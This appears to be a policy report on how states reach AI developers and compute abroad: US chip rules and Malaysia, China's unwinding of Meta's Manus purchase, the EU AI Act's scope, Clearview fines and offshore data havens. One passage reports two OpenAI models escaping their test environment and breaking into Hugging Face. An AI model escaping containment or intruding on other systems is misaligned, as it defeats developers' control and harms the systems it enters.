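Malaysia had strong economic reasons for its response. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor overall, with about 60 billion ringgit, ahead of China with about 38 billion. Malaysia has 55 data centres in operation and has approved 117 projects in all, many of which will need American chips. BIS had also threatened import restrictions, a lower status under US export rules and further licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

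Investors became more cautious. Samuel Tan, who heads a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had not pulled out but that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be used, though this is one anonymous person's guess. Data centres with a wider range of customers should be less exposed.

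### China's response and the charge of overreach

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and promised countermeasures if it continued (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The warning came days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). The new rule could become a bargaining chip, as the Affiliates Rule did in 2025.

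Most American supporters of tighter controls have wanted this step for years. Bresnick and two co-authors call the rule "long-overdue" and expect it to help American developers extend their lead.

The objection to long-arm jurisdiction predates the dispute over AI. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, the European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that the United States could not claim authority over people abroad merely because they had American equipment. By that reasoning, Malaysia alone should decide whether a Malaysian company may rent its own servers to a Chinese customer.

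The usual American reply is that a country may decide who gets its technology and on what terms. A buyer that dislikes the terms can buy something else, and no US official enters a Malaysian data centre to enforce them. BIS also argues that Chinese developers could use the computing power to train models that help with weapons, espionage or cyberattacks.

This reply is fairly convincing for chips that have not yet been shipped, because the buyer knows the conditions in advance. It is weaker for an operator that bought its chips without a licence in 2025, when BIS's published advice allowed it to rent them to anyone not otherwise restricted. It also doesn't justify threatening a whole country with import restrictions over what its companies do with their servers. However, a Malaysian operator that won the legal argument would still need Nvidia's next generation of chips, which the US government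 could refuse to license.

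## Manus: an AI company that moved from China to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to the American company Meta at the end of that year. Both companies were then outside China, but in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered them to cancel the deal, and they complied. China relied largely on Manus's Chinese origins, whereas US chip controls classify a company by its current headquarters.

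### From Beijing to Singapore

Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was founded in April 2022, and its engineers wrote the early version of Manus. The company's founder, Xiao Hong, still held a 28% stake in early 2025, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers and Partners. The group added a Singapore company around 2023, well before it released Manus. The law firm Proskauer describes a Cayman Islands parent, though Chambers and Partners could not verify the parent's name in public records.

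Manus launched in March 2025, and that spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. A Benchmark partner joined the board. By June the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore, cut its team in China and stopped serving users there, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue. It announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the purchase price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

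### What the move achieved under US rules

The move allowed Butterfly Effect to get around US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The company had a pressing reason to do this because the US Treasury was reviewing Benchmark's investment, as Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported on 9 May 2025.

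The US outbound investment rules apply only if a company is Chinese and does certain kinds of work, such as developing a large AI model. Benchmark's lawyers reportedly argued that Manus met neither condition. Their case on the work was fairly strong, because Manus mostly splits tasks into parts and passes them to other companies' language models. They also argued that Manus was not Chinese, since its parent was in the Cayman Islands and its staff were spread over several countries. This argument was weaker, because the rules count a company as Chinese if its main place of business is in China.

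Moving to Singapore only partly solved the problem, because the rules' 50% ownership test still applied. The definition in CustomsMobile's *Person of a country of concern* includes Chinese citizens living abroad, unless they are US citizens or permanent residents, so their shares count toward the 50%. Manus had Chinese founders and early backers such as Tencent, so it could have met this test even from Singapore. Meta could avoid the problem by buying out all the Chinese owners, which the rules allow.

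The move also made it easier to get American models and chips. Manus relied partly on Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic did not offer in China. A company run from Singapore with no Chinese parent could buy restricted Nvidia chips without falling under the headquarters test, although Manus needed them less than a company that trained its own large models.

The table applies both US tests to the company at each stage. The answers are partly guesswork, because the full list of shareholders is not public and the chip rules do not define "headquartered".

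| Period | Facts | Headquarters test for AI chips | Outbound investment rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to May 2025 | Most of the team in China; companies in Beijing and Singapore | Probably Chinese | Chinese by place of business, but perhaps not doing restricted work |
| June to December 2025 | Headquarters and core team in Singapore | Not Chinese | Chinese if Chinese citizens and investors owned half |
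| 29 December 2025 to August 2026 | Owned by Meta | American, through the ultimate parent | Not Chinese |
| Since September 2026 | Headquarters in Singapore; Tencent among the owners; hiring in Beijing | Probably not Chinese, unless management moves back | Probably Chinese by ownership |

Under the headquarters test, Manus stopped being Chinese within a few months, although its founders and product stayed the same. In the spring of 2026, it would have counted as part of an American group while its chief executive was unable to leave China.

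### The Chinese review

On 8 January 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry, commenting on its investigation of the sale, said that companies investing abroad must follow Chinese law (Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026)). In March, officials summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. The officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them not to leave China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

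On 27 April, an office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The announcement was one sentence long and did not name Meta, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

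Meta had said the deal was lawful, but it soon began to separate the two businesses. From the start of June, it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems (The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026)). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that some users had generated since the sale (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026)). Tencent and other former shareholders bought the company back for $2 billion, and the founders took charge again on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

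In October, Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026). Its reported valuation was $4 billion (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026).

Manus had considered turning itself into a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In early December it was still based in Singapore, with just over 100 employees. It was also developing a product for the Chinese market and had started recruiting product and research staff in Beijing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026).

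### The powers China used and the ones it held back

China could choose among several laws, each relying on a different link to the company.

| Power | Link to China | Use in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment security review | A business with roots in China comes under foreign control | Basis of the April order |
| Technology export controls | The technology was developed in China and sent abroad | Ministry listed it for assessment; no public finding |
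| Data transfer rules | The data were collected in China or describe people there | Ministry listed them; no public finding |
| Outbound investment rules | A company in China put money, shares or technology into a foreign one | Ministry listed them; no public finding |
| Travel restrictions | The founders were in China | Used, according to press reports |

China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly". Review rules in force since 2021 require the parties to notify the government before a foreign investor gains control of a business in fields such as important information technology. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that control can mean owning more than half the shares, or having a strong influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A Chinese lawyer quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the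 Manus Case* argued that Meta and Manus should have notified the government but did not.

The NDRC faced a difficulty because the company Meta had bought was in Singapore. It got around this by referring to a "project" instead of a company in its order. Chambers and Partners interprets the word to mean that the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta were one continuous matter. This interpretation is an inference, since the government never explained its reasoning. The parties could not appeal the decision.

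China's export controls, which might seem the more natural tool, may not have covered Manus's technology. The most relevant entry in the country's export catalogue covers AI interfaces only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or the country's minority languages. If the technology was covered, its transfer to a foreign buyer needed approval, and Zhou argues that the Chinese authorities would not have dropped that requirement because of the move to Singapore. Officials did not have to decide whether it was covered, because they could judge the deal as a whole in the security review.

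The data rules had a similar weakness. They would have applied to any important data or personal information that Manus took out of China, but the company had closed its Chinese service months before the sale.

### How China enforced the order

Chinese officials could restrict the movements of the two founders, who were in Beijing, but could not seize shares in Singapore or delete files on Meta's servers. The founders could travel within China but not abroad, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. The *Wall Street Journal* described the restriction as advice and not a formal exit ban, though the difference was probably small for the founders. The commerce ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

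Their citizenship may have made the summons harder to refuse, but the restriction worked only because they were on Chinese territory. If they had stayed in Singapore, China would have needed Singapore's help to detain them. Similarly, Turkey could arrest Lieutenant Demons of the *Lotus* once he had come ashore in Constantinople.

The travel ban on the founders also gave China some assurance that the parties would obey. In August the *Financial Times* reported that China planned to lift the ban, and that regulators had told Manus they would leave its business alone once the split from Meta was complete (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*). Lianhe Zaobao has since reported that both founders are free to travel.

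China also had financial leverage over Meta, which had much more to lose from a long dispute than from giving up Manus. Although China blocks Meta's platforms, Meta's Chinese advertising business brought in $18 billion in 2024, about nine times the price of Manus, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026).

No other government resisted the order. Singapore said that nobody had broken its laws and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to a Caixin headline. The White House issued no statement in the days after the order. Geopolitechs suggests that Washington also had doubts about the deal, because some American officials and lawmakers were already uneasy about investment in Chinese AI.

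### Paper relocation and real relocation

A company can relocate on paper by registering a new parent and changing its official address, but relocating in substance means moving its engineers, managers, code, data and customers. Butterfly Effect had done some of the paperwork by 2023, while its developers were still in China, and in 2025 it moved much of its actual operation. There is good evidence that it moved staff and closed its Chinese service. The evidence is weaker for its code and training data, because the company has not publicly described any transfer of them.

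Under US rules, it helped Manus to move its people and management, and moving only its registration would have achieved little. But China objected to the transfer of staff and technology, which CGTN complained had left the company in China "hollowed out". If Manus had moved only on paper, China could have acted directly against a working business in Beijing. Because the business had really left, officials had to rely on leverage over the founders and Meta's other interests.

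A company cannot change where its engineers first built its product, so a test based purely on origin would bind it permanently. Zhou describes a somewhat narrower test, under which a company that moves offshore is still subject to review if its technology, staff, data or operations remain materially connected to China. That connection could fade as the company rewrites its product and hires elsewhere. Chambers and Partners observes that nobody can say in advance how much connection is enough to trigger review.

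A later case shows how much easier it is to leave a business out of a deal when it is physically in China. According to Lianhe Zaobao, China blocked the Japanese group SoftBank from buying the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB because the purchase included operations in China. The two companies then considered excluding those operations. Manus did not have that option, because the Chinese government objected to the sale of the whole project.

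Reversing the sale was also harder than just returning shares. According to the US commission, full compliance would have required Meta to destroy all the data, technology and documents it had acquired. Engineers on both sides will still remember what they learned, and the commission notes that Manus's team may have picked up useful knowledge from Meta.

### Effects on other companies

Other start-ups with Chinese roots had moved before Manus, including HeyGen, which went to Los Angeles, and Wiz.ai, which went to Singapore. The Chinese government has since tried to stop others from leaving. By May 2026 it had ordered the AI company MiroMind not to relocate and given similar warnings to Moonshot and StepFun, two model developers considering stock market listings. Sinolytics' *No more middle ground* cites media reports that officials had also informally advised companies including ByteDance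 not to take foreign investment without clearance.

China's securities regulator has been discouraging "red chip" structures, in which a Chinese business lists its shares through an offshore parent. The law firm Withers reports that the regulator wants companies to list their Chinese entity directly in Hong Kong. This would make it harder to repeat what Manus did, because the top company would be Chinese from the start.

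*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that founders are cancelling plans to move abroad, make acquisitions or raise American and European money. There is better evidence of official pressure than of how many companies would otherwise have left, since founders rarely announce plans they have dropped.

Supporters of the intervention argue that Manus used Chinese engineers and resources to build its product, then tried to avoid review by presenting itself as Singaporean. A researcher at the commerce ministry's academy said on state television that more companies would do the same if the government allowed it. The United States has also acted regardless of where a company is registered. In 2020 it ordered ByteDance, whose parent is a Cayman company, to give up TikTok's American business, almost three years after the purchase that business was built on.

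Critics mainly object that founders cannot plan around a rule the government has not explained. Chinese AI companies also need foreign money, because private investment at home was stagnant in 2025. Founders who expect to need American investors may now set up abroad from the start, and China would then lose them earlier.

China can reasonably justify the intervention as protecting its right to review foreign takeovers. The argument that it protected controlled technology is weaker, because no Chinese authority has publicly found that Manus's technology was on the control list. The harm to founders is also hard to judge from Manus, because it found new investors at about twice the price Meta had paid, while a less famous start-up might have had trouble replacing an American buyer.

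## The EU AI Act and models trained outside the Union

China claimed authority over Manus because of where its engineers had built the product. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies when a developer offers a model to customers in the Union, mostly regardless of where the developer trained it. Moving a training run to Malaysia therefore doesn't reduce a developer's duties under the Act if it wants to sell the model in France. But a developer that keeps its model out of the Union has almost no duties under the Act, however dangerous the model is.

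### Why the Act follows the product

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between member states. The Act's first recital gives its purpose as improving how this internal market works. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. Lawmakers took the Act's method from product safety law. A toy maker in Shenzhen can run its factory as it likes, but its toys must meet EU standards before anyone sells them in Europe.

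A rule covering training on EU territory would have been easy to avoid, since developers could have trained elsewhere and then sold the model in the EU. It would also have burdened European developers more than their foreign competitors. A rule covering models placed on the EU market treats both groups alike. It also doesn't directly regulate data centres in countries such as Malaysia, so it invites fewer objections than the American chip controls.

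Two provisions in Article 2 of the EU AI Act matter most for offshore work. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the Union market, wherever the providers are. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) if people in the Union use the system's output. This second provision mentions only systems, not models. A model is the trained network itself, while a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants.

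Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. As a result, a company could train a model in Finland, sell it only in America and have no duties under the Act's model rules. European data protection and copyright law would still apply to the work in Finland.

### The scope rules applied to four examples

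If a developer based outside the Union trains a large language model in a rented Malaysian data centre and sells access to it in France, it places the model on the Union market. According to the definitions that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, "placing on the market" means first making a model available in the Union in the course of business, even free of charge. The developer must therefore document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The owner of the data centre has no duties, because it only rented out machines.

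The copyright duty is the Act's most direct attempt to regulate training done abroad. *Recital 106* applies it "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the developer copied the works, so that no developer gains an advantage in Europe through lower standards elsewhere. The developer has to respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining under EU law.

It is uncertain whether the recital can extend the policy duty to training outside the Union. Copyright is territorial, so copying a French novel in Malaysia is normally governed by Malaysian law. The binding article requires a policy "to comply with Union law" on copyright, and a developer could argue that Union law did not apply to anything it did in Malaysia. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes this as an extraterritorial gap. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*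 notes that the recital extends only the policy duty and does not mention the separate duty to publish a training summary. The recital makes better sense as a condition of sale than as an extension of copyright. The Commission could act against a developer without a proper policy, but a novelist suing in Paris would probably still have to show an infringement in France.

The developer must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it starts selling, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Many open-source developers are exempt. Article 54 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, deal with the representative instead of the developer. A representative that has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. This arrangement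 gives officials an address, a set of documents and sometimes a warning, but the fines for breaking the model rules fall on the developer, not the representative.

In the second example, the developer never sells the model, and only its own staff outside the Union use it. Article 2(1)(a) does not apply because nobody has placed the model on the Union market. Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital cannot widen Article 2, so this sentence probably does not extend the Act to a model used only in Singapore. It matters more to a company that uses such a model in its Paris office.

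In this second case, the company could still profit from Europe by using the private model to design products or write software, then selling those in France. Read literally, the output rule might cover the AI system that wrote the software. But most of the duties for AI systems concern listed high-risk uses, banned practices and the labelling of AI content, so ordinary software would trigger few of them.

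The third example is a European firm that sends data abroad and gets results back. An employer in Lyon might send job applications to a contractor in Kuala Lumpur, whose AI system ranks them and returns a shortlist. The system never enters the Union. Recital 22 of the Act describes a nearly identical arrangement and cites preventing circumvention as a reason for the output rule. The Act therefore covers the contractor, and it classifies ranking job applicants as a high-risk use.

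Article 2(1)(c) applies if the output "is used in the Union", while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. A contractor whose customer forwards the results to Lyon without telling it would fall outside the Act under the recital's wording, but perhaps not under the article's. Most of the contractor's duties also do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk recruitment systems until December 2027.

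Finally, the developer could withhold the model from Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with versions of its Llama models that process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2 granted no rights in those versions to people or companies based in the EU. A developer that withholds its model generally has no duties under the Act, but another company may build the model into a product and sell the product in Europe. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the original developer remains responsible unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the Union. If it has, the duties pass to the company that built the product, which may struggle to summarise the training data because it has never seen it.

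### What the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption adds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which the Commission says includes loss of control over the model. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

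The presumption counts all the computation used in training, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting the run between Malaysia and Norway. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a text updated to 27 July 2026, keeps the threshold at 10²⁵ and lets the Commission amend it. The US outbound investment rules set a limit at the same number, but for a different purpose.

Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a provider can contest it with evidence of what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. That power could matter for efficient developers, since DeepSeek's V3 used only about a third of the threshold amount of compute.

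A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. This suggests that notice could be due during training, but Article 2(8) excludes development from the Act until a model goes on the market. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the AI Office had promised to clarify duties during development, but that the guidelines did not significantly explain them. A developer that has not decided whether to sell in Europe can reasonably argue that it does not owe notice yet.

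The Commission also relies on the developer to report how much compute it used for training. It can check the reported total against the number of chips and the length of the run, or against the size of the model and its training data, but it has no inspectors in Johor to confirm those details on site.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts. The Commission can also demand documents and order a provider to correct a problem, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

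The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents foreign providers in the EU and had found the supervisors very cooperative before August. The requests suggest the AI Office now expects providers to have their documents and representatives ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could be especially useful for work abroad that officials cannot observe.

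The AI Office has limited capacity. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union), called on the Commission to give the office enough permanent experts.

Parts of the Act are still not in force. The same amending law moved the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Much of the high-risk regime depends on national enforcement, which is further behind. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, though the deadline was August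 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高.

### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

The AI Act is too new to show what happens when a foreign company refuses to pay a fine, but European data protection law has a longer record. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies outside the Union if their use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside it.

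Clearview AI, a company in New York, copied billions of photographs from the internet and sells police forces a tool that matches a face to them. The photographs include Europeans, and five regulators fined Clearview even though it has no office in the EU.

| Country | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | more than £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
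| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying the order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The four EU countries fined Clearview almost €96 million in total, and none is known to have collected anything. Clearview has no European customers to lose and no significant assets in Europe to seize, and American courts do not ordinarily enforce foreign fines. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová calls the company a test of Europe's data protection enforcement that is going badly so far.

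By contrast, people in the United States who sued Clearview under an Illinois biometric data law won a settlement in 2025 that gave them a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million. Their legal claim was no broader than the European regulators', but American courts had power over the company.

In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A conviction could restrict where the managers travel, much as van Anraat was safe from a Dutch court only while he stayed in Iraq.

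Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and whether that law applied to Clearview has been in dispute for years. In 2023 a tribunal held that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, largely because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal allowed most of the regulator's appeal. It held that British law covered Clearview's processing and sent the case back for a decision on the merits.

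Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The court must decide whether Clearview monitors people's behaviour, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether working for foreign states puts that processing outside the law's scope (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator, argues that only states can claim state immunity. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business.

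Clearview is willing to litigate, which suggests that the ruling harms it in some way. But even a complete victory for the regulator would only confirm that it had the power to issue the fine in 2022. The regulator would still have to collect the money from a company in New York.

### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, used the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through global companies. Companies do not want to leave the EU's large market, and following one strict standard everywhere is often cheaper than making a separate product for Europe, so foreign companies may follow EU rules even where no law requires it.

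At the end of March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Like Clearview, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. But OpenAI wanted Italian customers, so it added privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to object to training on their data, and ChatGPT was back online there within about a month.

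Losing the market can also cost far more than a fine. A developer that earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe, would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion for breaking the model rules, but exclusion would cost it $10 billion in annual revenue. A developer of the same size with only 2% of its revenue in Europe would lose $1 billion a year by leaving, and might prefer to leave if compliance was expensive or would reveal valuable secrets.

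The Act's effect should be strongest on choices that developers make during training, because training a separate model for Europe would cost too much. It is weaker on the finished service, which a company can easily switch off by country or release later in Europe, as Meta did with Llama. PPC Land reports that Meta also refused to sign the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance.

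### Dangers that arise before a sale

The most serious objection to relying on market access is that some dangers do not depend on a sale. Someone could steal a model's weights during training, the developer could use the model internally to build a more powerful one, or the model could escape the developer's control during testing.

Something close to this last case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect only days later. Even with those powers, an accident involving a model its developer had never offered in Europe would raise the problem of Article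 2(8).

The EU could answer part of the objection by making market access depend on how developers behave before a sale. For example, it could refuse to admit any model from a company that had not secured all its large training runs, including those for models it kept private. Recital 106 already takes this approach to copyright. Such a condition would probably work on OpenAI or Google, which have large European businesses, but it would have little effect on a government laboratory or a company that could earn enough from using its model privately. The Act also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

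Two American state laws depend less on a sale. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses a similar definition but also requires a link to the state. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Which developers it covers | Required link to the territory |
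|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties normally above 10²⁵ FLOP | The model is on the Union market |
| California SB 53 | Those training above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if they and their affiliates earn over $500 million a year | None stated |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers training above 10²⁶ operations | Someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York |

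SB 53 also requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A San Francisco company that trained a model in Malaysia and never released it would therefore have to report on it to California but not to the EU. The company could not easily ignore this duty, because its offices and managers are in California.

California would have much less power over a developer with no American business. SB 53 is not limited to developers in California, but the US Constitution limits a state court's power over defendants with no connection to the state. Even if a court imposed a penalty, which the statute caps at $1 million per violation, California would have the same trouble collecting it abroad as European regulators have had with Clearview.

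## Servers at sea and in orbit: HavenCo and its successors

Malaysia and Norway can regulate the data centres on their soil. In 2000 a company called HavenCo tried to avoid such regulation by renting out servers on Sealand, a wartime gun platform in the North Sea whose occupants claimed to rule an independent country. It presented the servers as beyond every other state's law. HavenCo found about ten customers and had all but collapsed by 2003. Companies are now designing AI data centres for ships and satellites, but nearly every such site falls under some state's jurisdiction.

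### HavenCo's legal theory

British forces built the platform, Roughs Tower, seven miles off the English coast during the Second World War. Roy Bates took it over in 1967, after a court had fined him for running an unlicensed radio station on another sea fort. That August the government put Royal Marines on standby and offered Bates £5,000 to leave, according to *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012). Bates asked for £90,000, stayed, and in September proclaimed the Principality of Sealand.

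In 1968 a British court acquitted Bates of firearms charges. The judge held that Parliament could make laws for British subjects anywhere in the world, but had meant the Firearms Act to apply only within ordinary territorial limits. Sealand's supporters read the ruling much too broadly, as recognition of its independence.

The programmers Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey founded HavenCo to create a data haven, a place that combines good computers with permissive laws. They assumed that a customer's home courts could not reach data on Sealand. But if the customer does business within a court's jurisdiction, the court can order it to produce the data and punish managers who refuse.

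HavenCo's founders assumed that international law would protect Sealand as a state. A German court had ruled in 1978 that it was not one, because a man-made platform was not territory and Sealand's supposed citizens shared no communal life. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea from three miles to twelve, which put the platform inside British waters. The founders saw some of this risk and told investors in their plan that, in the worst case, the company would accept British law and become an ordinary British hosting business.

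### Why the business failed before the law

HavenCo's business plan forecast revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and the company that provided service over it later went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, causing a two-month outage. HavenCo's satellite link carried only 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as on land.

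Most of HavenCo's customers were gambling sites. A gambling company that wanted to take payments in a country had to incorporate there, and it then usually rented servers there too. People who simply wanted to break the law had cheaper options, such as renting a server with a stolen credit card.

In 2002 the Bates family turned down a customer who wanted to stream films, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. That November the family took over HavenCo. Lackey said that the family broke the takeover agreement within days and owed him $220,000, but Michael Bates disputes this account. Lackey could have sued abroad, but a foreign court would probably have ruled that Sealand was not a state. The company's website went offline in 2008. Sealand later tried to revive the data haven and contacted one of the original investors, according to Mother Jones' *The World's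 Most Notorious Micronation Has the Secret to Protecting Your Data*.

HavenCo failed as a business without any government shutting it down. Grimmelmann argues that it failed from too little law, because Sealand had no independent courts to protect the company from its host. That explains Sealand's takeover of HavenCo well, but the company had only ten customers and was already in trouble by then. National law did more damage indirectly, because customers needed banks and companies in ordinary countries.

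### Ships, platforms and flags of convenience

On the high seas, the state whose flag a ship flies has exclusive jurisdiction over it, with a few exceptions. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a foreign warship board a merchant ship that it reasonably suspects of piracy, slave trading, having no nationality or, in some cases, unauthorised broadcasting. None of these grounds covers AI training. Under the convention, only the flag state or the accused officer's own state may prosecute over a collision, which reverses the result of the *Lotus* case.

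Shipowners can choose which state's flag their ships fly. *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) reports that more than 70% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage sails under flags of convenience, which are registries that accept foreign owners and impose fewer requirements. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. Guinea argued that it could ignore the registration of the *Saiga* in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines because no such link existed, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) rejected that argument in 1999. An AI developer could therefore register a ship in a state that had refused to join a treaty, and other states would normally have to respect the flag.

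Many open registries are fairly responsible, and some have removed tankers carrying sanctioned oil at the request of the sanctioning governments. Some of those tankers then moved to less established registries. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes letting other states disregard the flag of a state that knowingly shelters such ships, but most governments have not adopted this change. A ship with a false flag already counts as stateless, so any state may enforce its laws against it.

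Operators of platforms fixed to the seabed have less choice of jurisdiction. The coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and on its continental shelf where that extends further. American and Italian courts upheld action against would-be island nations off Florida and Rimini in the 1960s.

European governments dealt with pirate radio mostly by cutting off its support on land. The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts transmitted from Stations* (1965) required members to punish anyone who knowingly supplied or repaired an offshore station, advertised on it, or carried people and equipment to it. The ban covered everyone on a member's territory and the member's own nationals aboard any ship outside national territory. A member could extend the ban to stations on fixed platforms.

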